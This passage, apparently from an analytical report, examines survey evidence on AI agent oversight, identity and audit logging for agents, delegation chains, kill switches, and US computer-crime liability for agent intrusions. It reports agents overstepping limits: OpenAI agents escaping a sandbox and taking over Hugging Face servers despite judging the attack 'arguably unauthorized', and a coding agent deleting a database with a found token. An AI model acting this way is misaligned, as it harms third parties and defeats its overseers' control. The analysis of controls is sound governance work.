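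The 90% and 85% figures don't appear in the announcement of that survey. Gravitee (2026) reported that 47% of agents were not actively monitored or secured, and that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past year. The figures are also missing from IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026), which reports that the research firm Opinion Matters questioned 500 senior technology staff in the US and 250 in the UK, at organisations with more than 250 employees.

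Callahan also put the share of organisations with an AI security incident at 54%, well below Gravitee's 88%. The 54% seems to come from VentureBeat's *The agent security gap* (2026), so Callahan may have merged results from different surveys. VentureBeat's June survey had only 107 respondents. The 85% could be a garbled version of another Gravitee figure, that 85.6% of agents went live without full approval, which the statistics site Shadow AI Watch repeated. But an agent can lack full approval and still have an accountable owner. The 90% has no traceable source, and neither it nor the 85% should count as evidence.

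The 90% figure also seems to conflict with another article on the same site, in which Forkast reports that 89% of organisations have some means of observing their agents, according to LangChain, which sells tools for building them. The figures could both be true, because a company can monitor most of its agents and still miss one. Gravitee's 47% avoids this problem because it is a share of agents rather than companies, but it relies on managers' estimates of how many agents nobody is watching, which must be partly guesses. Gravitee also described the unwatched agents as at risk of "going rogue", a risk that no survey of managers could measure.

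### One survey, two impressions

In April, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that promotes good security practice, reported that 82% of surveyed organisations had unknown AI agents running in their systems and 65% had experienced an agent-related incident in the past year. Token Security, which sells security for agent identities, commissioned the survey.

Some of the survey's other results are less alarming. In a longer summary, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that 68% of organisations reviewed agents' permissions, 66% had clear guardrails and 59% clearly documented what their agents were for. It also words the 82% differently, as the share that had *discovered* an unapproved agent in the past year, which is partly a sign that they were looking. Organisations were weakest at retiring agents. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them, and the rest are likely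 to accumulate orphaned agents.

The 66% with guardrails and Kiteworks' 26% with purpose limits may differ because of how the questions were worded. Kiteworks asked about technical enforcement, whereas a written instruction to handle only refunds might count as a guardrail. The two results may both be accurate. Without anyone lying, a sponsor can therefore get a reassuring or an alarming number by choosing how strict a control to ask about.

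The news site Help Net Security covered three more surveys in 2026. The first, from January, was a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 67% of their organisations used agents to automate tasks, and that ownership of the agents' access was fragmented. The fragmented ownership supports the idea of an assignment gap, although several teams can sensibly share a job if each knows its part.

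In the largest of the three, a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, more than half reported that their AI could act on its own (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The 87% in the headline isn't very informative, because few managers would say their controls need no improvement.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) covers a survey in which 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and 49% could audit every action an agent took. Letting an agent act alone is reasonable if someone can check its work afterwards. But at least 21% of the organisations must be letting agents act alone without a full record, since 70% allow it and 51% can't audit everything. Those organisations would struggle to explain a mistake such as a wrongly issued refund.

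### Surveys from bodies with less to sell

ISACA is a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. It sells training and certificates, so it may gain a little from worry about AI, but it does not sell tools for shutting AI systems down. ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 professionals and found that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% thought they could do it within an hour and 7% thought it would take longer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack*. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down.

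A "don't know" answer is weaker evidence than a "no", because an auditor may be unaware of a switch that the engineers test every month. It still matters for responsibility, because a switch would be little help to the marketplace's support worker on a Saturday morning if nobody had told her about it.

ISACA also asked who was accountable for AI applications, and 20% of respondents did not know. That figure is a better guide to how many companies have not assigned accountability than the untraceable 85%, and it is much lower. It is still imperfect, because some of those respondents may work at companies that have named an owner, and some of the 28% who said board-level executives were accountable may have been guessing.

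The best government figure comes from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) collected answers between August and December 2025. It found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had security measures for the risks, according to the summary *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* on a Northern Ireland business advice site. No vendor chose the question, but a business that is only considering AI has nothing to secure yet, so this figure shares a weakness with Kiteworks' percentages. "AI" here also includes ordinary chatbots. The AI section is new this year, according to techUK's *Government publish the Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026*, so it can't show a trend yet, though the next edition could start to if DSIT keeps the wording.

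Official figures on adoption are also less dramatic than the vendors' accounts. According to *UK business data survey 2026* (2026), 41% of businesses that handle digitised data use AI, which works out at about 35% of all businesses. DSIT counted only 31% as using, adopting *or* considering it, so government surveys differ on how many businesses have AI. ONS (2026), the UK's statistics office, found that the average number of AI technologies per business hardly changed between September 2023 and June 2026. Adoption may therefore be slower among ordinary businesses than among the large companies that vendors survey. But the ONS count could miss an important change, such as a business replacing a chatbot with an agent that can pay refunds, because the business may still be using one AI technology.

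### Surveys that asked more than once

A few surveys repeat their questions over time, and their results are more mixed. The consulting firm KPMG reports that 54% of organisations were deploying agents in early 2026, up from 12% in 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share requiring a person to validate agents' output rose from 22% to 63%, so by this measure the control roughly kept up with adoption.

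The number of companies running agents without required human validation may still have grown. If the validation figures describe companies that deploy agents, the share of all companies in this position rose from about 9% at the start (78% of 12%) to about 20% by early 2026 (37% of 54%). It rose even though companies with agents had become more likely to require validation. Someone who deals with many companies, such as a security vendor, could therefore honestly report that things were getting worse. These estimates are rough because the starting dates differ by some months. They also cover only one control, which tired reviewers may apply badly.

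VentureBeat found a sharper change in the summer. It asked organisations that deploy autonomous agents whether they allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or were preparing to allow this within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that the share answering yes fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. OpenAI's admission on 21 July of its part in the Hugging Face intrusion may have frightened some companies, but the survey doesn't establish a cause. A 19-point drop in a month also suggests that some answers were fairly casual or that the two groups of respondents differed. Still, the drop is some evidence against the view that companies are simply racing ahead, and the survey measured a decision about agents rather than general anxiety about AI.

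### Flaws, patches and 22 seconds

Measurements of behaviour avoid some of the problems with surveying managers, but they tend to cover how well companies can keep attackers out rather than whether controls lag behind adoption.

David Weston said the volume of vulnerabilities had grown ninefold since March. That figure counts existing flaws that people and AI systems have discovered. Discovery helps if the software's maker finds the flaw first and users install the fix promptly. It becomes a problem when fixes arrive faster than staff can install them, which the call for "ruthless prioritization" was meant to address.

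Orca, a cloud security company, draws its data from scans of customers' systems. In a summary of Orca's findings posted by the Cloud Security Alliance, 81% of organisations running AI software packages had at least one known flaw in them, and 99.9% of alerts about AI flaws with an available fix remained unpatched. The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that almost nobody patches AI software, because an alert may disappear from the count once a company installs the fix, in which case nearly all the remaining alerts would be unpatched by definition. The number of days between the release of a fix and its installation would be a better measure. Orca also found a public exploit, a ready-made way to use the flaw, for half of the alerts, against 0.2% in its 2024 report. If Orca counted the same way both times, that increase is a better reason to worry about slow patching.

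Speakers' favorite figure came from M-Trends 2026, the annual report of Google's incident response business, Mandiant. *AI security skills gap widens across Black Hat USA* (Villamil, 2026) describes it as the median time from an intruder's first access to "full compromise", which fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds. Kiteworks describes the same statistic more precisely as the time before the first intruder hands access to a second criminal group, which may then need hours or days to do any damage. The two groups probably automated the 22-second hand-off or arranged it in advance, and neither requires AI. Kiteworks also quotes a figure of 27 seconds from the security company CrowdStrike for AI-assisted movement through a network, but that is the fastest case CrowdStrike has recorded.

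Kiteworks then argues that a company without an automated kill switch cannot respond fast enough to such attacks. This confuses stopping a company's own AI agent with stopping an intruder. A switch that shuts off the marketplace's refund agent would not stop an attacker who has stolen an engineer's password and passed it to an accomplice. The company would need to detect the theft and revoke the password.

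Purpose limits, kill switches, human validation, audit records and named owners are controls over a company's own agents. Finding flaws, patching them and reacting to intruders are defences against attackers. The first half of Anscombe's thesis is mainly about a company's own AI, so the 22-second figure isn't evidence for it. The two subjects sometimes overlap. The thieves at Binance turned one of its own AI tools against it, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox through an unpatched flaw. A company needs both kinds of control in such cases, but it can be good at one and still very bad at the other.

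### How far the numbers support "faster than controls"

Good evidence supports the modest claim that many organisations use AI without a reliable way to limit it, stop it or reconstruct what it did. Bodies with little to gain from this finding have also reported it, and it is consistent with the incidents at OpenAI, PocketOS and Binance, where basic controls were missing. Evidence about agents in particular comes mostly from vendors, because official surveys still cover AI in general.

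The stronger claim, that the gap between adoption and controls keeps widening, remains unproven. Kiteworks' comparison can't show it, and KPMG's figures can support or contradict it, depending on whether one counts the share of agent users with a control or the number of companies without it. A sensible reading is that companies usually add controls after they adopt agents, and that some later catch up.

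Vendors' interests give more reason to doubt the exact percentages than the overall finding that controls lag behind adoption. A vendor chooses which control to ask about, whom to include in the percentage and which result to put in the headline, and each choice can add ten or twenty points. Journalists and analysts then repeat the headline to readers who won't open the report. Any exact figure for how many companies can stop their agents is therefore doubtful, including the 53% and 67% worked out above, but it would be unwise to assume that vendors made up the problem to sell products.

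None of these surveys can show whether a particular company was careless. A marketplace that lost $40,000 of its sellers' money could point out that most of its competitors had no kill switch either. The sellers could reply that vendors, auditors and the government had been publishing warnings about missing kill switches for months.

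## Tracing an agent's action to a responsible person

Even if a company has decided who is responsible for its agents, it may be unable to tell after an accident which agent acted and on whose instructions. Whether it can tell depends mostly on the settings and records it put in place beforehand.

### One deletion, two log entries

Suppose the marketplace moved its customer database to a new server in the spring and kept the old copy. One evening Dana, a database engineer, tells an agent to delete the old copy and goes home. The agent deletes the live database instead. It is running under Dana's login, with all her permissions, so the database server writes this in its log:

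```
21:42:07   account: dana   action: delete database   target: customers-live   result: done
```

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, reports that systems often log an agent's requests in a way that makes them indistinguishable from the user's own. Suppose an agent acting for an employee, Dana, deletes a customer database. The log makes it look as if Dana deleted it, and nothing in the log supports her when she says the agent did. The log would look the same if she had deleted the database herself and blamed the agent.

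Suppose the marketplace had prepared better. The agent has its own account. Its owner is Omar, who manages the company's data. Lena, a platform engineer, has given it a two-hour permission to delete databases in one storage area, and Omar must approve each deletion.

```
time:         21:42:07
agent:        cleanup-agent-07        owner: omar
acting for:   dana
task:         "Delete customers-old" (ticket 3318)
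permission:   delete databases in storage area B, 20:00-22:00, granted by lena
approval:     omar, requested 21:42:01, given 21:42:05
action:       delete database         target: customers-live
result:       done
```

The agent still deletes the live database, because storage area B holds both copies and Omar pressed "allow". A tighter permission would have blocked the request.

| Question | Agent on Dana's login | Agent with its own identity |
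|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Answered | Answered |
| Did a person or an agent send the command? | Not answered | The agent |
| Who set the task, and in what words? | Not answered | Dana, who named the right database |
| Who let the agent delete things? | Not answered | Lena, who allowed too much |
| Did anyone approve this deletion? | Not answered | Omar, four seconds after the request |
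| Who has to explain it? | Dana, by default | Omar, as the owner |
| Was anyone careless? | Not answered | Not answered |

The longer entry has most of the fields that Microsoft recommended in July, but it lacks a reference number linking the agent's request to what each system did with it. Microsoft also warns that an investigation can stall even when all the logs are intact, because nobody had settled whose identity the agent was using.

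Dana's own words matter too, because without them nobody could tell whether she had named the wrong database or the agent had picked it. Kotz, in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, describes two industry coalitions making a similar request to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asking for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution".

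### An inventory and an owner

None of this works for an agent that the company doesn't know it has. TheCUBE Research points out that some agents arrive inside products a company already uses. It recommends an inventory that records why each agent exists, who owns it, which systems it can reach and what authority it has. Joint guidance published in May by the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and their partners also tells organisations to compare their registry regularly with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any unregistered agent. Refusing access is probably more useful than the list, because it gives staff a reason to register their agents.

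Even that would miss the agent using Dana's login, because the database server can't tell it apart from Dana. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, says that agents running on employees' own machines make a central register hard to keep. It also says that the "secure path" has to be the "easy path" for consumers, or they will keep sharing their passwords with agents. The same is surely true of engineers, and Dana will lend the agent her login if a separate account takes two weeks to arrive.

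Each agent needs a named owner and a written purpose. Microsoft recommends fresh approval whenever the work changes materially, because access tends to grow without anyone reviewing it. In its example, a team gives an agent read-only access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and grants it broader access than it needs. TheCUBE Research also suggests a review when the underlying model changes. The agent's behaviour may change even though its account and permissions stay the same.

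*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which ties an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent a temporary right to act. Lena's permission expired at 22:00, but Omar still owned the agent the next morning, when somebody had to explain the deletion. In *Identity and Authorization*, Kolhe (2026) recommends revoking an employee's agents when the employee leaves, to avoid orphaned agents. This is a safe default, but it could halt a process that other people depend on.

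### Identity and limited permission

At a Black Hat session covered by IANS, OpenAI's Fotis Chantzis said, "You can't really authorize what you can't identify." He recommended giving each agent a distinct identity, limiting its permissions to its immediate task, and keeping an audit trail of the tools and systems it used.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say each agent should have its own cryptographic keys. The agent's software signs a request with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever sent the request held that key. If 50 agents share the key, the signature doesn't show which of them sent the request, and withdrawing the key stops all 50. OpenAI's research agents shared a login for the package server they took over, so the login alone could not show which agent had done what.

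If a thief uses an agent's credentials, the log will look normal. Many agents carry bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. According to NIST, a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession can prevent many such thefts from succeeding, because the sender must also prove possession of a matching secret key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

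Agents can also come across other people's credentials. PocketOS's coding agent used a token it had found to delete the company's database. If the marketplace's agent found Dana's password in a configuration file and used it, the log would again show only Dana, even if the marketplace had carefully set up a separate account for the agent. Separate identities therefore depend on routine maintenance, such as removing old passwords from files.

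Least privilege limits the damage when identity controls fail. Microsoft advises putting time limits on an agent's permissions while keeping its account stable. The marketplace's agent might keep one account for years but have permission to delete databases for only two hours. An investigator could then look for earlier mistakes under the same account. Microsoft also recommends separating the roles for reading and changing data, and checking what an agent's permissions allow in combination. Access to email or a code repository may seem harmless on its own, but an agent with both might be able to do something nobody meant to allow.

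It is harder to say how narrow the permission should be. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, but they left the question open. This is a real difficulty for an agent that investigates faults, because it may need to look almost anywhere. Lena does not have that excuse, since she knew which database Dana wanted to remove and could have named it.

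### A record of who delegated what

A delegation record links the agent's authority to the person it is acting for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* proposes identifying both the agent and that person in the credential the agent presents. One common token format already has a field, `act`, for the party acting on someone else's behalf. The database server can then copy both names from the credential into its log without relying on the agent to report who sent it.

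Payment companies have tied the record more closely to the action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate mathematically bound to the contents of a transaction, and the system returns a receipt. If databases worked this way, Dana would sign a mandate to delete `customers-old`, and the server would reject a request to delete `customers-live` because it didn't match the mandate.

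In *Who Authorized That Tool Call?*, a review of the talks at Black Hat, Wysopal argues that systems should be able to establish which event authorised each sensitive action, and that the evidence has to come from the system, not from the model's own explanation. He co-founded Veracode, which sells software security testing, so he has an interest in verification, but one talk he describes supports his argument well. Researchers had found software for running agents that accepted anything formatted like a model's instruction, without checking where it came from. In some cases the model had never run. An ordinary log might then attribute the action to the agent when an intruder had imitated its output.

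### Approval for the actions that matter

Omar can't approve every step, so the marketplace has to choose which ones need his approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ranking actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They list system resets and the deletion of critical records among those that need a person's approval. They say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when to require approval. Otherwise, an agent that classed the deletion as routine tidying would never have asked Omar.

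Whether an action can be reversed depends partly on the company. Deleting a database may ruin a small company that has no backup, but is a nuisance for one with an hour-old copy elsewhere. Chantzis shared his Black Hat session with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. IANS summarised the session's advice as automating high-volume tasks that staff can reverse, while keeping human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or do irreversible damage. Better backups would therefore let the marketplace ask for fewer approvals.

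Besides causing delay, asking for approval too often can lead to what NIST warns is "consent fatigue", in which people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading them. NIST compares this to an attack on login systems in which the attacker floods someone's phone with prompts until the person accepts one. Fisher and Galluzzo conclude that approvals given this way undermine the accountability they were supposed to provide.

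One remedy they mention is a "flight plan", a set of actions that a person approves in advance. Omar could have read a plan to delete `customers-old` in the afternoon, and the system could have stopped the agent when it departed from the plan. The wording of a request also matters. Omar could learn almost nothing from "Allow cleanup-agent-07 to continue?", but he would have had a fair chance of spotting the mistake if the request had read "Delete the live database of 310,000 customers, last backed up nine days ago?"

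### Logs that the agent can't change

In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to the logs, and holding any log-deletion request until a person has reviewed it. At the marketplace, the database server would write the log entry and send it to separate storage that neither the agent nor Dana could alter.

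Keeping every record is expensive, and the agencies note that agents produce long chains of reasoning and much repetitive data, which makes it hard to find anything useful. But a company that keeps less can discard the wrong records. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's responses, without the tools it called or the permissions it used, looks like an audit trail but is useless to an investigator. In Omar's case, the eight-line entry is more useful than 100 pages of the agent's reasoning, though the reasoning might help explain why the agent chose the wrong database.

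### A kill switch and someone to use it

Microsoft says staff should practise shutting an agent down, including disabling its account, replacing its passwords and undoing its work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, part of a technical standard for Australian government bodies, groups kill switches with rollback (returning a system to an earlier state).

Rollback would have helped the marketplace more than a kill switch. The deletion took only a moment, so a kill switch could only have prevented the agent's next actions.

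*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent designs, describes one called VERA that keeps a shared agent available while at least one independent grant of authority remains valid. This is useful when an employee changes teams, because her colleagues keep their access. In an emergency, however, withdrawing one employee's grant might leave the agent running for everyone else. The company needs a separate stop that overrides every grant, and staff need to know whether they are withdrawing a grant or stopping the agent.

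They also need clear permission to use it, which the support worker who spotted the odd refunds never had. The marketplace could put someone on duty each night with written authority to stop any agent, and promise not to punish them for a reasonable false alarm.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose Dana's agent had not deleted the database itself but had passed the job to a storage agent belonging to the infrastructure team, which then passed it to an agent run by the company's cloud supplier. The last log entry might identify only the supplier's agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar failure in which planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve a payment. Each agent works within a limited scope, and it becomes difficult to establish which agent or design choice caused the error.

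Agents' actions are hard to trace to a person partly because of the software that connects them. *AIP* (March 2026), a proposal for a new identity protocol, examined two widely used standards. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Agent-to-Agent connects them to one another. The paper found that when agent A gives agent B a task, no mechanism verifies A's authority, limits B's or records the hand-off. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, which appeared in November, credits Agent-to-Agent with standard ways to authenticate the parties and set broad permissions, but these still don't tie authority to a particular operation.

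*SARC* (2026) sets out what a record of a hand-off should contain. Each entry would list the whole chain from the original person to the last agent, and say which agent planned the action, which one carried it out, which tool it used and which rules the system checked. It would also record the authority that the chain had as a whole. If *A*(*p*) is the set of actions that *p* may take, the authority of a chain running from the person *p*₀ to the last agent *p*ₖ is

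*A*(*p*₀) ∩ *A*(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ *A*(*p*ₖ)

where ∩ means "only what both sets contain". Dana may delete any database. Her agent may delete only `customers-old`. The storage agent may delete anything in storage area B, and the supplier's agent may delete anything the marketplace keeps with it. All four sets contain only `customers-old`, so the server would refuse to delete the live database, even though Dana could have deleted it herself. This also guards against what security people call a confused deputy, a powerful agent that somebody with little access tricks into acting for them.

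*SARC* adds that a summary can destroy the record. If Dana's agent notes only that "the storage agent decided to delete the database", nobody can later tell whether the storage agent chose the target or received it from whoever instructed it.

A company can also restrict how authority is delegated. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation, including granting all powers without constraints, granting only some powers, allowing at most *K* hand-offs, and requiring approval from *n* of *m* people. A limit of one hand-off would have kept the job from reaching the cloud supplier's agent. If two of three managers had been required to approve the job, Omar's click would not have been enough, though each manager might have assumed that the other had read the request.

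*AI Identity* (2026) argues that the question of who authorised the final action in such a chain "has no answer in any production system", meaning any system in real use. That seems too strong for a company that runs all the agents itself, which can record each hand-off in its own database. The claim is more convincing when the chain involves more than one company. The marketplace would then have to rely on its supplier's records, and the supplier would have a reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes. Signed records that neither side could alter would help, but *AI Identity* describes the main proposals as "pre-production".

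### Standards without much testing

NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. The February concept paper asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an action back to a human's authorisation. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The planned result is a practice guide that shows companies how to build such a system from products they can buy. Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series of posts in October. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre running the project, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's replacement for "AI".)

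The initial project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. Booth and colleagues explain that organisations have more control over their own agents. But leaving out external agents means the guide may not help much with the chains that are hardest to trace.

The lack of a finished guide is a weak excuse for failing to trace the actions of a company's own agents. NIST says the essential tools, such as short-lived tokens with tight limits, exist today. The marketplace could have given its agent a separate account and a permission that expired after two hours, without waiting for a new standard. The marketplace has a better excuse for failing to trace an action through its supplier's agents.

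There is little evidence that these measures help investigators. Most research from 2025 and 2026 proposes designs and explains why they should work. *AIP* found no single implemented protocol that combined the features it considers necessary, including limits that tighten with each hand-off and a record of the completed work. The government guidance presents its recommendations as best practice and cites no trials of them.

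A useful trial would stage the same accidents several times, give some investigators logs like Dana's and others fuller ones, and measure how often and how quickly they identified the right people. It would also have to include stolen credentials and missing entries, because real logs are rarely complete. Even without a trial, it is clear that investigators can distinguish Dana from her agent only when an entry has two names. It is much less clear how many accidents the extra records would prevent, or whether a small company could afford to keep them.

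Companies that sell identity products can be too optimistic about them. Kolhe, who works on agent security at the identity company Okta, argues that every agent security problem is a problem of identity and authorisation. The case of the overturned lorry is a counterexample, because a separate account, a named owner and a perfect log would not have stopped the mistaken refunds.

### Owners in name only

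The fuller log shows that Omar approved the deletion, but not whether he was at fault. Approving it in four seconds looks careless, but less so if the request didn't name the database, or if he had already answered 200 requests that day and his manager had complained about delays. Lena may have had a good reason for her broad permission, such as a storage system that offered nothing narrower. An investigator would have to interview them both and read what Omar saw on his screen.

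The fuller log could even make the outcome less fair. When the log shows only Dana's login, the company at least has to admit that it doesn't know what happened. The fuller log has Omar's name in two places, and the company may be tempted to investigate no further. If he had no real chance to prevent the deletion, making him the owner mainly gave the company someone to blame.

Simple arithmetic can show, before an accident, that a person has more requests than he can read. Suppose Omar owns 40 agents and each sends him 25 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, those 1,000 requests take a little over eight hours, which leaves no time for the rest of his job. Whoever gave him 40 agents should have known that he would stop reading the requests.

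Besides time, an agent's owner needs the authority to refuse to put it into service, narrow its permissions and stop it without asking anyone. TheCUBE Research leaves the business accountable for a process while the security team enforces the controls, which is sensible as long as the security team acts on the owner's requests. If Omar had asked for a narrower permission in June and Lena's manager had turned him down, the manager would have more to explain than Omar. The log of the deletion would not include that exchange, so the company should record refused requests as carefully as approvals.

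## Whether an intrusion nobody ordered is a crime

A good log can show who launched an agent and who widened its access. A prosecutor would also need to prove what those people knew or intended, because most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act. That is seldom hard to prove against a human hacker, since a person who spends days breaking into a company's servers knows what they are doing. OpenAI's agents spent days in Hugging Face's servers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known they were there.

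### What the US statute punishes

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The current text, in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, protects any computer that affects interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad, so it covers Hugging Face's servers. Congress defined "person" to include companies, so prosecutors could charge OpenAI as well as its staff.

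| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about damage | Usual maximum for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2): obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 if, for example, the information is worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A): sending harmful code or commands | Knowingly sending them | Intentional | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B): reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | Reckless | 5 years |
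| (a)(5)(C): other damage | Intentional access without authorisation | None needed | 1 year |

The 10-year and 5-year maximums for damage apply only if the harm reaches a listed level, such as $5,000 of losses within a year.

Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. PocketOS's deleted database would easily count, although PocketOS had put that agent to work itself. Copying Hugging Face's private code is harder to call damage, because the originals were still there and still worked. A prosecutor would have a stronger argument that the agents impaired the integrity of the 41 servers on which they ran their own commands. According to Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, Hugging Face also had to rebuild machines, replace its passwords and keys, and hire forensic specialists. Those costs are "loss", which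 Congress defined separately. The offence of obtaining information does not require damage.

None of the four offences would cover the marketplace's refund agent. However bad its decisions were, it had permission to use the payment system, so it did not gain unauthorised access.

### Who got in, and who meant to

Above the Law finds every element of the crime in OpenAI's own announcement, if one looks only at the agents. They deliberately sought access to Hugging Face's systems, used stolen credentials and obtained information. The article cites the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who argue that the law should judge intent by how a system functions, without asking whether it has a mind. But that test would show only that the software had intent, and a court can't punish software. The article concludes that OpenAI and its staff have a very good case that they are not criminally responsible.

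A prosecutor therefore has to connect the access to a person or a company, and the simplest way is to treat the agent as a tool. If a tester tells an agent to break into a rival's server, the tester has accessed that server, just as if he had written a program to guess its passwords. If he instead learns on Monday that his agent is inside a stranger's server and leaves it running until Friday, a prosecutor could argue that the access was intentional from Monday onwards. If he learns of it only after the victim has shut the agent out, perhaps nobody ever intended the access. OpenAI's account of the July intrusion fits this last case, because its staff linked the agents to the intrusion a week after Hugging Face had ended it.

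A bolder approach would treat the agents as though they were OpenAI's employees. US companies can be guilty of crimes that their employees commit in the course of their work, so the comparison that Anscombe credited to Weston would have consequences in court. One of the agents wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, which would be damning evidence if an employee had done it. Under this approach, a company could no longer avoid guilt by delegating to software, but a company that had taken every reasonable precaution could be convicted because of text that a model produced.

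There is little precedent on what intentional access means when a defendant says he never knew about it. In an older article in the New York University Law Review, the legal scholar Orin Kerr observed that defendants had challenged the mental element of computer intrusion laws only over damage. They accepted that they had knowingly entered a computer without permission but denied that they had meant to harm it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) thinks that entering a computer without permission would plainly be a crime if a human did it knowingly, but that the question becomes more complex when an AI agent does it.

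A pending case about a shopping agent may not help much with this question. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard argument in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an agent that shops for its users. Amazon says Perplexity broke the CFAA by failing to disclose when the agent was shopping for a person, while Perplexity calls this an "alarming expansion" of the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, describes the dispute as being about whether a user's permission is enough when Amazon objects. Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon, so the judges can decide whether the visit was authorised without considering an agent that went somewhere nobody sent it.

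State law can be worded differently. California's computer crime statute covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a system or causes someone or something else to access it, and a nonprofit has relied on it in a civil suit against OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Because the statute covers causing access, it matters less whether OpenAI or its agents got in, but the statute still requires OpenAI to have acted knowingly.

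### The argument from recklessness

Within two weeks of OpenAI's admission, three lawyers at Ballard Spahr proposed a way to hold a company criminally liable without showing that it wanted a break-in. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write that a prosecutor could use the offence of reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B), and argue that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk. The company gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, deliberately disabled the safeguards and left a restricted route to the internet. Ballard Spahr advises companies on this kind of legal risk, so it has some interest in the risk looking large.

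The wording of the offence is a serious obstacle to prosecution. It applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, by doing so, "recklessly causes damage". A man who breaks into a hospital's server to look around and crashes it with a clumsy scan fits that description. A company that carelessly releases a program does not commit this offence, even if the program does far more harm, because the company never intended to access anything.

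The neighbouring offence, (a)(5)(C), requires intentional access, damage and loss, but no particular state of mind about the damage. Proving recklessness as well mainly raises the usual maximum sentence from one year to five. The main obstacle is therefore intentional access, because a prosecutor who can't prove it can't establish either offence. Cohen and colleagues quote the intentional access requirement but don't explain how running a test would satisfy it.

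Their argument about recklessness has become stronger since they made it. Above the Law wrote in July that the test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, because OpenAI had tried to contain the models and removing guardrails is standard practice in such tests, much like taking the brakes off a car for a crash test. Both pieces appeared before OpenAI revealed the three warnings. Restarting the tests two days after agents had taken over a server looks much worse than removing guardrails. But a prosecutor would have to show that somebody at OpenAI recognised a danger to other people's computers, and on 5 July its leaders still thought they were dealing with a break-in to one of the company's own.

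### The Morris worm

On 3 August the security expert Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, which he called another experiment that escaped the lab.

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he wrote the worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to the appeal judgment, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show how poor network security was. He released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from. To avoid clogging machines, the worm checked whether each one already had a copy. Morris worried that programmers would protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response.

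The one-in-seven rate produced far too many copies of the worm. Machines crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and dealing with the worm cost each site from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

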